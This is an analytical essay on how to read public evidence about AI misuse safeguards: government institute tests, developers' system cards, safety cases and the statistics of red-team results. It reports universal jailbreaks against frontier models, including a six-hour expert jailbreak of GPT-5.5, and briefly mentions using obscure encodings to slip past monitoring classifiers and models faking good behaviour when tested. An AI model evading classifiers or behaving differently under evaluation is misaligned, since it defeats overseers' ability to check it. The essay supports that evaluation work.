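# Public reports as evidence that AI safeguards work: institutes, developers, incidents and control descriptions

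## What it means to say that a safeguard works

AI safeguards are measures meant to stop an AI system from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. The companies that build the most capable models need them because much of the knowledge a model uses to help a vaccine researcher or a network engineer would also help someone planning an attack. Very few people outside those companies can examine a safeguard directly, so most have to rely on published documents such as government tests, companies' accounts of their own models, and incident reports. Their judgment of whether a safeguard works therefore depends partly on how they read these documents.

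### The measures, and who reports on them

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, has catalogued common safeguards and their known weaknesses. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It changes the model's behavior but leaves its underlying capability intact, and the Forum acknowledges that further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo it. Users can also get around it with a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to evade its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, so an attacker doesn't need a new one for each question. Classifiers are separate automated systems that read requests, outputs or a model's internal signals and block what they judge harmful. Their builders have to balance recall, the share of harmful items a classifier catches, against the number of harmless requests it blocks.

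Other safeguards act on the user or on the model's surroundings. Account enforcement means that a company suspends or bans people who keep sending suspicious requests, and in serious cases reports them to the authorities. Restricted access limits a model or feature to people whose identity or purpose the company has checked. A sandbox is a closed computing environment that limits which files, networks and tools a model can reach when it acts on its own. It should limit the damage even if every other safeguard fails.

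Several kinds of publication report on safeguards. Government institutes, chiefly the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Department of Commerce, test models and publish some of the results. Developers issue system cards, which describe a new model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Many also publish a safety framework, which sets out how they intend to manage catastrophic risks. New laws increasingly treat these frameworks as a way of holding companies to account, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines twelve of them. Outside researchers run the same attacks against several companies' models and compare the outcomes. Incident reports describe what happened when something got past the safeguards. Providers also describe their controls to customers, sometimes with an auditor's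 opinion attached. Much of the test evidence comes from red-teaming, which means attacking a system as an adversary would.

### Five things a claim has to state

The statement "the safeguard works" omits most of what a reader needs to check it. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the rate at which a test draws harmful answers out of a model is not a property of the model alone. The rate also depends on the testers' methods, how they scored the answers, how they sampled, and the threat model they assumed, meaning who might attack, with what skill, access and budget, and to what end. A reader of a published claim therefore needs to know five things: the configuration, the attacker and their access, the harm, the success criterion and the date.

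The configuration is the exact combination of model version, safeguards, settings and access route. It matters because companies do not use their best defences on every system. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of the Institute's testing, attributes much of the difference between systems to how much effort each company put into defences and which of its systems it chose to protect. Some access routes also lack safeguard components that others have. Users of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can switch off the extra monitoring.

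What a test shows also depends on the attacker's skill and access. The attacker may be an expert or a novice, and may have an ordinary account or grey-box access, meaning some inside information or privileges that an ordinary user lacks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many developers deliberately give their testers at least as much access as they expect real adversaries to have. If these testers fail to get past a safeguard, that is stronger evidence that it works than if ordinary users fail, but their success doesn't show that an ordinary user could get past it too.

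Whether a safeguard works also depends on the type of harm. The UK AI Security Institute found that the same model could take experts far longer to jailbreak for biological misuse than for other malicious requests, because some classifiers cover only one category of harm and refusal training handles the rest.

Reports that use similar terms can have different criteria for a successful attack. UK AISI uses "strong universal jailbreak" only for an attack whose answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which tests a particular classifier system, attackers faced eight target queries, and an answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the score of an unsafeguarded model's answer. If an attack earned 60 per cent of that score on all eight queries, the safeguard would have failed by the second criterion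 but probably held by UK AISI's.

The date of a result matters because attackers publish new methods and developers block old ones. An undated result could describe a system that no longer exists.

A typical vague claim, such as "the model's safeguards against biological misuse work", can be made more specific using a published result. UK AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. For the earlier one, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness. For the later one, the more specific claim would be: *an expert red-teamer at UK AISI needed more than seven hours to develop a new universal jailbreak against a leading AI system released in 2024 or 2025, after which the system complied with biological misuse requests at a high rate.* This version is much more useful than the original, though considerably less reassuring and still not quite complete.

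| Part of the claim | What the Institute states | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | A leading system, "Model B", with its safeguards | Name, version, settings, access route |
| Attacker and access | An expert red-teamer | Whether the expert had privileges that a user lacks |
| Harm | Biological misuse requests | The requests themselves, which the Institute withholds for safety |
| Success criterion | A universal attack with a high rate of compliance | The exact rate, and whether a novice could use the answers |
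| Date | A system released in 2024 or 2025 | The day of the test |

The Institute has reasons for some of the gaps. It aimed to show trends rather than rank companies, and publishing the requests would help people who want to cause harm. But a customer cannot use this result to judge a particular product, however careful the test was.

### Four claims that often pass for one

A safeguard can exist without being switched on, be switched on without being effective, or lose its effect over time. When a company says only that a safeguard exists, people tend to assume that it is also switched on, that it is effective, and that it has remained effective.

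A developer can show that a safeguard exists with documentation alone, if it is specific enough to make clear what the safeguard covers. A statement such as "we use classifiers to block weapons requests" is evidence of this kind. So is most of the content of a safety framework, though it is often less direct evidence because it describes what a company intends to do.

Whether a safeguard is switched on has to be checked separately for each model, access route and kind of request. The UK AI Security Institute reports that coverage can be uneven even within a single category of misuse, with models answering some malicious requests without a jailbreak. A developer may also legitimately give vetted safety or medical researchers a version with looser refusals. Evidence that the safeguard is on should come from a test of the live product through the route its users take, or from an independently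 checked record of the deployed settings; a test on a research build is not enough by itself.

Testing whether a safeguard is effective requires attacking it. A developer can usefully measure a classifier's recall on a fixed set of harmful prompts, but this doesn't test the classifier against people who change their approach after a refusal. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing components both singly and together, because parts that work in isolation can have weaknesses in combination. High recall for one classifier therefore falls well short of showing that the whole system of safeguards will stop a determined person.

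A safeguard that was effective at launch may not be effective now. Evidence that it still works has to be newer than the latest relevant change to the model, to the safeguards or to what attackers know, which in practice means repeated testing and monitoring during deployment. Such evidence also shows that the safeguard exists and is on. The reverse is not true, so even a long, well-written description of a classifier gives no reason to believe that it stops anyone.

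### What successful and failed attacks can show

If a company claims that nobody can bypass its classifier, a single bypass that others can reproduce refutes the claim, no matter how many earlier attempts failed. Those failures could never have proved the claim, because they show only that particular attackers did not bypass the classifier with the time and access they had.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an outside comparison of leading companies' flagship models, describes two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, only as "robust to all jailbreaks tested". The tests automatically combined jailbreaks from a taxonomy of over 60 common ones, so they don't show whether the models would resist jailbreaks that a patient specialist built by hand. UK AISI's specialists had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested by the time of their trends report.

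A bypass disproves the claim that a safeguard cannot be bypassed, but not the weaker claim that bypassing it takes an expert seven hours. The bypass may even be the evidence for the weaker claim.

How much is a run of failed attacks worth? Kaur works this out for the simplest case, a fixed set of test prompts, and the answer is less lopsided than one might expect. Compare two hypotheses: either the model gives a harmful answer to a fraction *p* of such prompts, or it is a safer model that does so half as often. If *n* independent prompts produce no harmful answer at all, the odds on the worse hypothesis get multiplied by

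[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ

AdvBench, a public test set, has 520 prompts. With that many prompts and a suspected rate of one in a hundred, the multiplier is about 0.07, so a clean result cuts the odds nearly fourteenfold. At one in a thousand the multiplier is 0.77, which should hardly change anyone's mind, and at one in a hundred thousand it is practically 1. Larger tests help, but for rates below roughly 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts would not halve the odds. Nobody knows whether the true rates for the most catastrophic kinds of misuse are that low, but if they are, developers cannot show safety by counting refusals.

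If the model gave harmful answers at the one-in-a-hundred rate, we would expect about five among the 520, so seeing only one is evidence that the true rate is lower. Whether one failure outweighs many successes therefore depends on the claim being tested. A single reproduced harmful answer shows that the model can produce one, and no number of clean results could show that it can't. If the claim is about how often the harm happens, a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure, as long as the harm is common enough that we would have expected to see it.

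Kaur then extends the calculation from fixed prompts to skilled attackers, where the useful quantity is how well an attack distinguishes weak safeguards from strong ones. Suppose a red team breaks nine in ten weak safeguards and one in ten strong ones. A single failed campaign by that team divides the odds that the safeguard is weak by nine, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts would at a suspected rate of one in a thousand. If the team instead breaks nine in ten weak safeguards and 85 per cent of strong ones, its failure divides the odds by only 1.5. These figures are illustrative, and Kaur did not measure a real team. They suggest checking whether the testers behind a published null result broke anything else with the same methods. *AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the tests two models withstood turned up numerous universal jailbreaks in Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. This makes the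 two models' good results more informative than they would be alone, though only about attacks of that kind.

One weakness of the calculation is that it assumes the trials are roughly independent, while real attackers learn from each attempt. Kaur regards the behaviour of adaptive attacks on rare harms as the most important open question for the approach.

### From a test result to a statement about risk

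Whether seven hours of expert effort is enough of a barrier depends on who is likely to try to get past the safeguard and how easily they give up, so an argument has to connect the measured effort to those likely attackers. Safety engineers call such an argument, when written down, a safety case. The British Ministry of Defence's standard, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adopts for AI, defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

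The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, sets out how to evaluate safeguards against misuse of AI models. The Institute recommends that a developer begin by turning its policy into a requirement for the safeguards. For example, "Users may not use the model for cyber attacks" would become "the safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyber attacks with the model", which a tester can check, especially if the developer also specifies which attackers it has in mind. The developer should then list its safeguards. Some prevent people with access from drawing out harmful behaviour, some keep dangerous people from getting access, and some maintain the other safeguards. Next, the developer should gather evidence, with third parties either collecting or reviewing it, and plan regular reassessment. Finally, it should write down why the evidence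 and the plan together satisfy the requirement, show this to outsiders for criticism, and ideally publish a version with the sensitive parts removed.

These principles leave the developer to decide how much evidence is enough. In May 2025 a group from UK AISI, Redwood Research and other organisations proposed one way to decide, in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025). They imagine a developer whose model would give real help to an attacker if it had no safeguards. The developer therefore cannot use the easiest argument, that the model is too weak to matter, and its case depends entirely on the safeguards.

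The assumed attacker is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who must work for more than two weeks to have any chance of causing large-scale harm. Experts on the threat write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team tries to get the model to answer them, in any order, and a grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). This produces a curve for each tester that relates hours spent on evasion to requests fulfilled. Account bans would keep interrupting the work, so a time penalty replaces each ban. A separate team estimates the size of that penalty by trying to get around the identity checks.

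This fact about the red team supports a conclusion about attackers only if the red team is at least as capable as they are. To ensure that, the developer in the example hires people for their skill at evasion, pays them well for success, gives them no shares in the company, and lets them use anything a novice could use, including jailbreaks for sale on black markets. If all these conditions hold, real novices should need at least as long as the testers did.

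The step from effort to risk goes through what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. Its core is one formula:

annual risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts a year, *D* the damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) the chance of success for somebody who invests time *t*, and *f*(*t*) the distribution of how long people are willing to keep trying. The developer computes the formula once for a world without the AI model and once for a world with the safeguarded model. The difference is the risk that the model adds. Safeguards change only *p*(*t*), by making success take longer.

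As an invented example, suppose a novice needs 100 answers and the model without safeguards would supply five a day, so the novice would have them after 20 days. Suppose the red-team curves suggest that getting 100 answers past the safeguards takes 30 days longer. The novice then has the same chance of success on day 50 as they would have had on day 20 without safeguards. If half of all would-be attackers last 20 days but only one in twenty lasts 50, a tenth as many people get that far. If the attackers were all very patient, the same delay would barely reduce the number.

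A safeguard that works at launch can fail a week later if somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, so the imagined developer keeps its red team working throughout the deployment. It also promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month of seeing the estimated risk heading for the threshold. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate the sudden collapse of all safeguards. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold because novices need time to exploit the failure. They say that the month is arbitrary and that the argument fails for harms that take only a few days or a few requests.

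In a safety case, the red-team result supports one branch of the argument. The developer must also show that no other route to harm matters, that the deployed safeguards are at least as strong as the tested ones, that it will react in time, and that the safeguards will stay in place. Several parts of the argument, including the choice of requests and the parameters of the uplift model, rest on expert judgement. The argument also assumes that the model behaves in deployment as it did in the test. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could undermine this assumption. The example relies partly on the view that language models did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. That judgement was about the models of spring 2025 and must be made again for each new generation. Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy with highly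 uncertain parameters, but think it better than no model. That seems right, if only because it forces a developer to write down assumptions that are missing from a result like "seven hours".

Feakins and colleagues, who are safety engineers, make a more basic objection, which is that safety cases for AI mostly treat a system as safe because its developer could not find problems with it at release. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduced the danger, and that its not crashing in tests is only one part of the argument. Without that history, a safety case can become what the field calls "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision already made. The UK AI Security Institute has admitted that it does not yet know the best way to write safety cases for frontier AI. The misuse example partly answers the objection,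 because its red-teaming continues for as long as people can use the model. But it starts from a finished model, and hardly any of its evidence concerns how the developer built that model.

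## Reports by government AI institutes

Government testers usually see a model shortly before its release, after the developer has made most of the decisions that shaped it. They can do little to judge how carefully the developer built the model, but they can attack its safeguards before any customer depends on them. Because of this, and because they don't work for the company that wants to sell the model, their findings are some of the best public evidence about safeguards. Developers still influence that evidence at several points, from the choice of model version to the wording of the published result.

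### How a model reaches the testers

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI test new models with developers' permission. *Updates on AISI's work*, an index of UK AISI's publications, describes the institute's collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. UK AISI added a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026 that expressly includes safeguard testing.

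CAISI's partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024. On 5 May 2026 its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI has also renegotiated the older agreements to fit directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the two older partnerships "ongoing". Meta is not among the five companies, although Tom's Hardware concluded that every major American frontier developer now takes part. The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release, sometimes in classified environments and with staff from other agencies. NIST's announcement mentions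 no minimum testing period and no duty to publish the findings.

The access a developer gives testers largely determines what a test can show. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company gave each institute two checkpoints, or saved versions of the model. The first was representative of the version it planned to launch, and the second refused fewer cyber requests. Testers use the second kind to find out what the model could do for an attacker without its safeguards. CAISI's specialists tested the first checkpoint and switched to the second when they met refusals.

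NIST says CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It also says developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. A capability test of such a model doesn't show whether the safeguards hold, so the total is not a count of safeguard tests. NIST doesn't say in the announcement how many of the evaluations tested safeguards.

Most results have stayed private. The UK AI Security Institute shared its findings primarily within government and with AI companies until December 2025, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Exceptions included two joint evaluations that it published with its American counterpart in late 2024.

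American policy has since moved further towards secrecy. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model, under confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order rules out any mandatory licence. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role.

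The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalized the voluntary framework. It had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using the framework, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in September.

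The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects more specifically that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside party with the right expertise can catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money, and leaving the final decision with the agencies. This would probably make the capability measurements more trustworthy, but it would provide much less information about safeguards, because the order covers how well models can carry out cyberattacks and not how well they resist jailbreaks.

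### What UK AISI found when it attacked safeguards

UK AISI has published more on that question, mainly in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. For the chapter on safeguards, UK AISI staff posed as attackers and tried to extract answers that broke the developer's policy. UK AISI reports that they found universal jailbreaks in every system, and that these jailbreaks reliably produced answers nearly as accurate as those of an unsafeguarded model.

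The chapter's main example is a pair of unnamed systems released six months apart. An expert took ten minutes to jailbreak the first for biological misuse and more than seven hours to jailbreak the second. Both finished attacks achieved a high rate of compliance and worked about equally well, so the roughly fortyfold difference is entirely in the effort needed to develop them. The Institute credits this kind of progress to extra layers of protection that several companies had added, such as classifiers that monitor conversations in real time, and to faster repair of known jailbreaks. It expects a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop an attack like the second one.

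The Institute also warns that a model's compliance with a dangerous request "may not be indicative of risk", because the measure doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. This comparison therefore uses a weaker criterion for success than the chapter's general claim, which is about accurate answers.

Another part of the report has some of the missing evidence. Non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This suggests that untrained people can use the models' answers, at least to write a protocol. But the Institute doesn't connect this study with the jailbreak times, and without that connection neither ten minutes nor seven hours can be converted into a probability of harm.

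The Institute says that progress can look "rapid or very muted depending on which systems and misuse categories are measured". Basic jailbreaks that anyone can find worked on some very recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. Models resist requests for biological misuse better than requests for other kinds of misuse. This may be partly because a category with few harmless uses is easier to block without annoying legitimate users. Open-weight models were broken about as quickly as the less well defended closed ones, and their developers cannot repair a weakness afterwards because they no longer host the model. Closed models can also become more vulnerable when a developer lets customers train them further.

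The Institute found little sign that more capable models are better at resisting attacks. Using results from a public competition in which people attacked AI agents, it compared each model's resistance with its score on a difficult science test. Capability accounted for under a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Greater capability can even help an attacker. If a model understands an obscure language or encoding that the weaker classifier monitoring it does not, an attacker can use it to communicate with the model undetected. Customers therefore can't infer a model's safety from its general capability.

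The two newest safeguard results in the UK AI Security Institute's index, both dated 26 October 2026, concern specialised biology models, not general-purpose assistants. One examines whether developers can keep a model from learning dangerous material by removing it from the training data. This method is attractive for open-weight models because users can't simply switch the protection off. In the *Trends Report* of December 2025, the Institute had only early evidence that it worked and was unsure how targeted it could be. The Institute now finds the method "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning" (further training by the user) for open-weight protein models. The other study tests whether coding agents can rebuild published biology tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools achieves less than it seems to.

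### Expert hours as a unit

UK AISI has broken every system it tested, so its breaking another one is little evidence of how strong that system's safeguards are, as Kaur's comparison of red teams implies. Only the time it needed can distinguish strong safeguards from weak ones, so the value of its results as evidence depends heavily on how well that time measures safeguard strength.

The time needed to break a safeguard depends partly on the attacker. An expert brings techniques from earlier tests, and the measured time excludes the months spent learning them. It depends even more on what is already public. The system broken in ten minutes might have taken the same expert hours before its weakness became known. Similarly, the system that took seven hours could be broken in ten minutes if somebody published the new attack and the developer failed to fix the weakness. Automation can also reduce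 the human hours needed, even when the safeguard is as strong as before. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best defended systems.

Another problem is the small number of observations. The UK AI Security Institute gives one time for each of the two systems and attributes it to "an expert red-teamer". In its capability tests, it usually repeated each task ten times per model. Jailbreak searches are harder to repeat because someone who has found an attack can't forget it, so each repetition needs another expert.

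A rough calculation gives an idea of how much one search can tell us. Suppose that an expert has the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every hour of work, and that experts need μ hours on average. The chance that a search lasts longer than *t* hours is then

P(*T* > *t*) = e^(−*t*/μ)

A single seven-hour search gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.9 to 277 hours for the average search time. If five experts worked independently and averaged seven hours, the interval would narrow to roughly 3.4 to 22 hours. These intervals come from a formula that actual searches don't follow exactly. Experts learn as they search, which should make the times vary less, but they also differ in skill, which should make them vary more.

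The comparison between the two systems is somewhat better supported. In this simple model, if both had equally strong safeguards, the second search would last at least forty times as long as the first in about one pair out of 41. That figure applies only to a pair chosen in advance. Someone who attacked thirty equally strong systems once each would typically find that the slowest attack took more than a hundred times as long as the fastest. The Institute presents its pair as an example and does not say how it chose them.

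It is still reasonable to conclude that the later system was better defended, which explains the difference better than luck does, but I would put little weight on the number forty. The earlier system had a weakness that anyone could look up, while the expert who attacked the later one had to invent a new attack. Companies had also strengthened their defences in ways that should slow attacks.

The time it takes to find an attack is also only one part of how dangerous the attack is. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft scheme from the Frontier Model Forum for rating cyber jailbreaks, open for comment until 21 December 2026. The scheme scores each jailbreak from zero to three on four measures: how much capability the attacker gains over what is available elsewhere, how many kinds of attack it opens up, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Expert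 hours are relevant only to the last of these. The Forum treats the capability gain as the most important, since a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new hardly matters however quickly they find it. The Forum advises against relying on the scheme while it is still a draft, but scoring ease of use separately from ease of finding is already useful, because a jailbreak that a novice can copy in a minute once an expert has spent a week finding it is a very different problem from one that needs an expert every time.

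### The test of GPT-5.5

UK AISI tested a named model, GPT-5.5, and the outcome shows how much can go wrong between testing a safeguard and verifying that it works. The model had enough cyber capability for its safeguards to matter. OpenAI reported in its system card, published on 23 April 2026, that the model completed one of UK AISI's simulated attacks on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. The simulation has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. UK AISI judged that the model might be able to attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if given initial access, though the simulation lacked the active defences that many real networks have.

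OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to refuse clearly harmful cyber requests. A fast classifier picked out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second, slower model blocked answers it judged to be high-risk. The company could also review, restrict or ban suspicious accounts, and it limited some of the more sensitive capabilities to verified defenders.

UK AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. It got the model to produce forbidden content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model acts over many turns. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times. UK AISI could not verify that the final configuration worked, which OpenAI attributes to "a configuration issue in the version provided".

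The Decoder's report on the Institute's findings instead places the configuration issue in the "deployed version". If the fault affected only the copy that OpenAI had prepared for the testers, the public product's safeguards may all have been working, and only the check on them was lost. If it affected the deployed product, ordinary users may have had access to a model whose safeguards were not set up as intended. Both accounts can be literally true only if the testers were using the deployed version, and OpenAI's single sentence on the subject doesn't make clear which version was affected.

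OpenAI also had outside red-teamers attack the cyber safeguards, and it reports that the launch configuration blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks "from these campaigns". As worded, that claim doesn't include UK AISI's jailbreak, which OpenAI describes in the preceding paragraph. Even if OpenAI did block it, blocking a known jailbreak is easier than withstanding an expert who is free to look for another. The missing experiment was to give UK AISI's testers the repaired system and measure how long they needed to jailbreak it again.

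OpenAI released the model without that experiment, after its internal safety advisory group concluded that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. The group may have had good reasons that the card leaves out, but UK AISI's public evidence covers only the earlier configuration, against which an attack succeeded.

The six hours are not safely comparable with the seven that the unnamed system's biological safeguards withstood, because the requests were different, the tests took place at different times, and the experts may have been different people. UK AISI had usually found jailbreaks outside biology much easier, so six hours for cyber misuse might even have been a fairly good result. The system card gives margins of error for UK AISI's capability scores, but not for the six hours. On expert-level tasks, for example, GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once in five attempts 90.5 per cent of the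 time, plus or minus 12.9 points.

### How independent the institutes are

OpenAI chose both the model version and the queries for that test. It makes sense for the developer to choose the queries, because a safeguard is supposed to enforce the developer's policy and the developer knows best what that policy prohibits. But "every query" therefore covers only the dangers that OpenAI thought to include. This probably didn't make OpenAI's safeguards look better in this case, because the attack succeeded on the whole set. The choice of queries would matter much more if the attack had failed, because readers would need to know whether the queries were hard to get answered or just few in number.

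The institutes also depend on developers for access, and a company that dislikes its results could decline to take part next time, which gives testers some reason to be tactful. The published record doesn't suggest that UK AISI has softened its overall findings. It has told the public that it broke every system it tested, and it has disclosed an incident in its own cyber testing. But it may be showing tact when it leaves out the names of systems. Companies may well be more willing to open their systems to testers who won't publish a ranking. Without the names, though, customers who learn that some recent systems yield to basic jailbreaks can't find out which ones, and the developers of those systems avoid embarrassment that might have led them to do better.

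Selective publication is harder to assess from outside. The UK AI Security Institute describes the *Trends Report* as a selection of aggregated results. The Institute had evaluated more than 30 systems by then, but the safeguards chapter doesn't state how many its experts had tried to jailbreak, or how the jailbreak times were distributed across all of them. A table of anonymous times for every system would have protected the companies just as well and shown whether the fortyfold improvement was typical. The gap is larger in the United States, because classified results may never become public.

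Some findings reach the public only in a developer's summary, and the statements in it can differ in credibility. OpenAI had no obvious motive to invent a successful attack on its own product, so its report of the six-hour jailbreak is credible even without UK AISI's account. Its statement that it then improved the safeguards is in its interest, and the testers could not confirm it. Even an accurate summary can leave out important details. OpenAI's paragraph on the test doesn't mention how many experts took part, whether the account bans that an actual attacker would face were in force, or which layers of protection the jailbreak got past. Only UK AISI or OpenAI could supply those details, and the summary of the GPT-5.5 post in UK AISI's index covers only what the model can do.

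## Developers' tests of their own safeguards

A developer can test its safeguards more thoroughly than a government institute can, because it can read a classifier's internal signals, replay real conversations and run automated attacks on a huge scale. It publishes some of the results in a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, covers three models, of which GPT-5.6 Sol is the most capable. About ten of its pages describe safeguards against biological, chemical and cyber misuse. Those pages still apply to current products because, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, both released in September, have the same safeguards.

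### What the GPT-5.6 card contains

OpenAI calls the safeguards section "a public summary of our internal Safeguards Report". The internal report includes details that could help attackers. It informed the recommendation of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the decision to release the models, so the decision-makers saw more evidence than the public can. Some of this secrecy is clearly justified, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI left out a particular result because publishing it would be dangerous or because it would be embarrassing.

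The section begins with threat models. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on catastrophic risks, the company treats all three models as "High" in biology and cybersecurity, one level below "Critical". In biology it worries mainly about novices who try to make or obtain a known biological or chemical threat. It assumes that they would need repeated, tailored help at many steps, so it worries less about a single harmful answer and relies on frequent refusals and bans to slow them down. In cybersecurity it considers three disasters: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a self-spreading attack on widely used software, and a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking. Such an attack would take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. OpenAI argues that if each exchange needed its own jailbreak, the attacker's effort would grow exponentially, so it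 concentrates on universal jailbreaks.

OpenAI then describes its layers of protection. It trains the models to refuse harmful requests. Two of the three models also have activation classifiers, which track the model's internal signals as it writes. If harmful content seems imminent, they pause the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it. All three models have a two-stage monitor for biology and cybersecurity, similar to the one on GPT-5.5. OpenAI calls the slower second stage a "safety reasoner". It gives refusal scores for the models and recall figures for the monitors, then describes its red-teaming, account bans and special access for vetted users.

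OpenAI concludes that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the section doesn't explain how that conclusion follows from the measurements. It doesn't state what refusal score or recall would have been too low, or which jailbreak would have delayed the release. It also doesn't convert its figures into an estimate of harm, which Clymer and colleagues do in their example.

### Refusal scores

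OpenAI tested refusals in biology with synthetic prompts held out of training, prompts from red-teaming, and prompts from real use. On the "severe" prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.943 and its predecessor GPT-5.5 scored 0.958, where 1 would mean that no answer was unsafe. OpenAI calls this "a slight safety regression". Sol was also much better than GPT-5.5 at answering harmless biology questions, scoring 0.989 against 0.917.

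These changes are easier to see as errors per 1,000 prompts. The figures for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, come from the later card. The older models' scores in that card are the same as in July.

| Model | Severe requests answered unsafely | Dual-use requests answered unsafely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39 | 45 | 304 |
| GPT-5.5 | 42 | 74 | 83 |
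| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57 | 89 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 30 | 22 |

From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, each model refused fewer harmless requests than the one before but gave unsafe answers to more harmful ones. This would happen if OpenAI had mostly been moving the line between what a model answers and what it refuses. Moving the line can't explain why GPT-6 Astra does better than GPT-5.5 in every column, so OpenAI has probably taught it to tell harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately.

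The drop from 0.958 to 0.943 might be partly noise. OpenAI doesn't report the number of biology prompts or a margin of error. If each model answered a separate random set of prompts, each set would need about 1,600 prompts for a drop of this size to be statistically significant at the usual 95 per cent level. Fewer might be enough if both models answered the same prompts. The improvement on harmless requests is much larger, so about 65 prompts per model would be enough to detect it.

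These scores also describe the model without its monitors, so 57 in 1,000 is not the rate at which the product gives dangerous help. In a separate test, the monitors missed 5.2 per cent of biology cases. Multiplying the two rates gives about 3 in 1,000, which would be right only if the monitors were no more likely to miss a request that had already got past the model. OpenAI trains the two layers separately to "decorrelate" them, which should help, but it doesn't report how often both fail on the same request.

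The choice of prompts can matter far more than any of this. In the September card, OpenAI published results for a different set of severe biology prompts, which attacker models had written to get past earlier GPT models. Tested without its monitors both times, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 10.3 per cent of these prompts (95 per cent confidence interval 7.4 to 13.5), compared with a score of 94.3 per cent on the July prompts. OpenAI rightly points out that a low score was to be expected from prompts obtained this way, but someone who seriously wants a weapon will look for prompts like the September ones.

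### Ten messages past a classifier

OpenAI is also preparing for future models that might help experts create new biological threats. It developed six tasks to stand in for this work and had red-teamers attempt them. Its safeguards identified 93.5 per cent of the key prompts, which OpenAI calls an early result.

Suppose an attack needs ten messages, the safeguards catch each message with a probability of 93.5 per cent, and a single detection ends the attack. If the misses are independent, the chance that all ten messages get through is

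(1 − 0.935)¹⁰ = 0.065¹⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹²

or about one in 740 billion. On this calculation, nobody would ever succeed.

The calculation holds only if a detection ends the attack. If the safeguards block a message but leave the account open, the attacker can rephrase and try again. Getting ten messages through would then take 154 attempts on average (10 / 0.065), which is tedious but possible. So the company's bans, and how easily a banned person can open a new account, may matter as much as its classifier.

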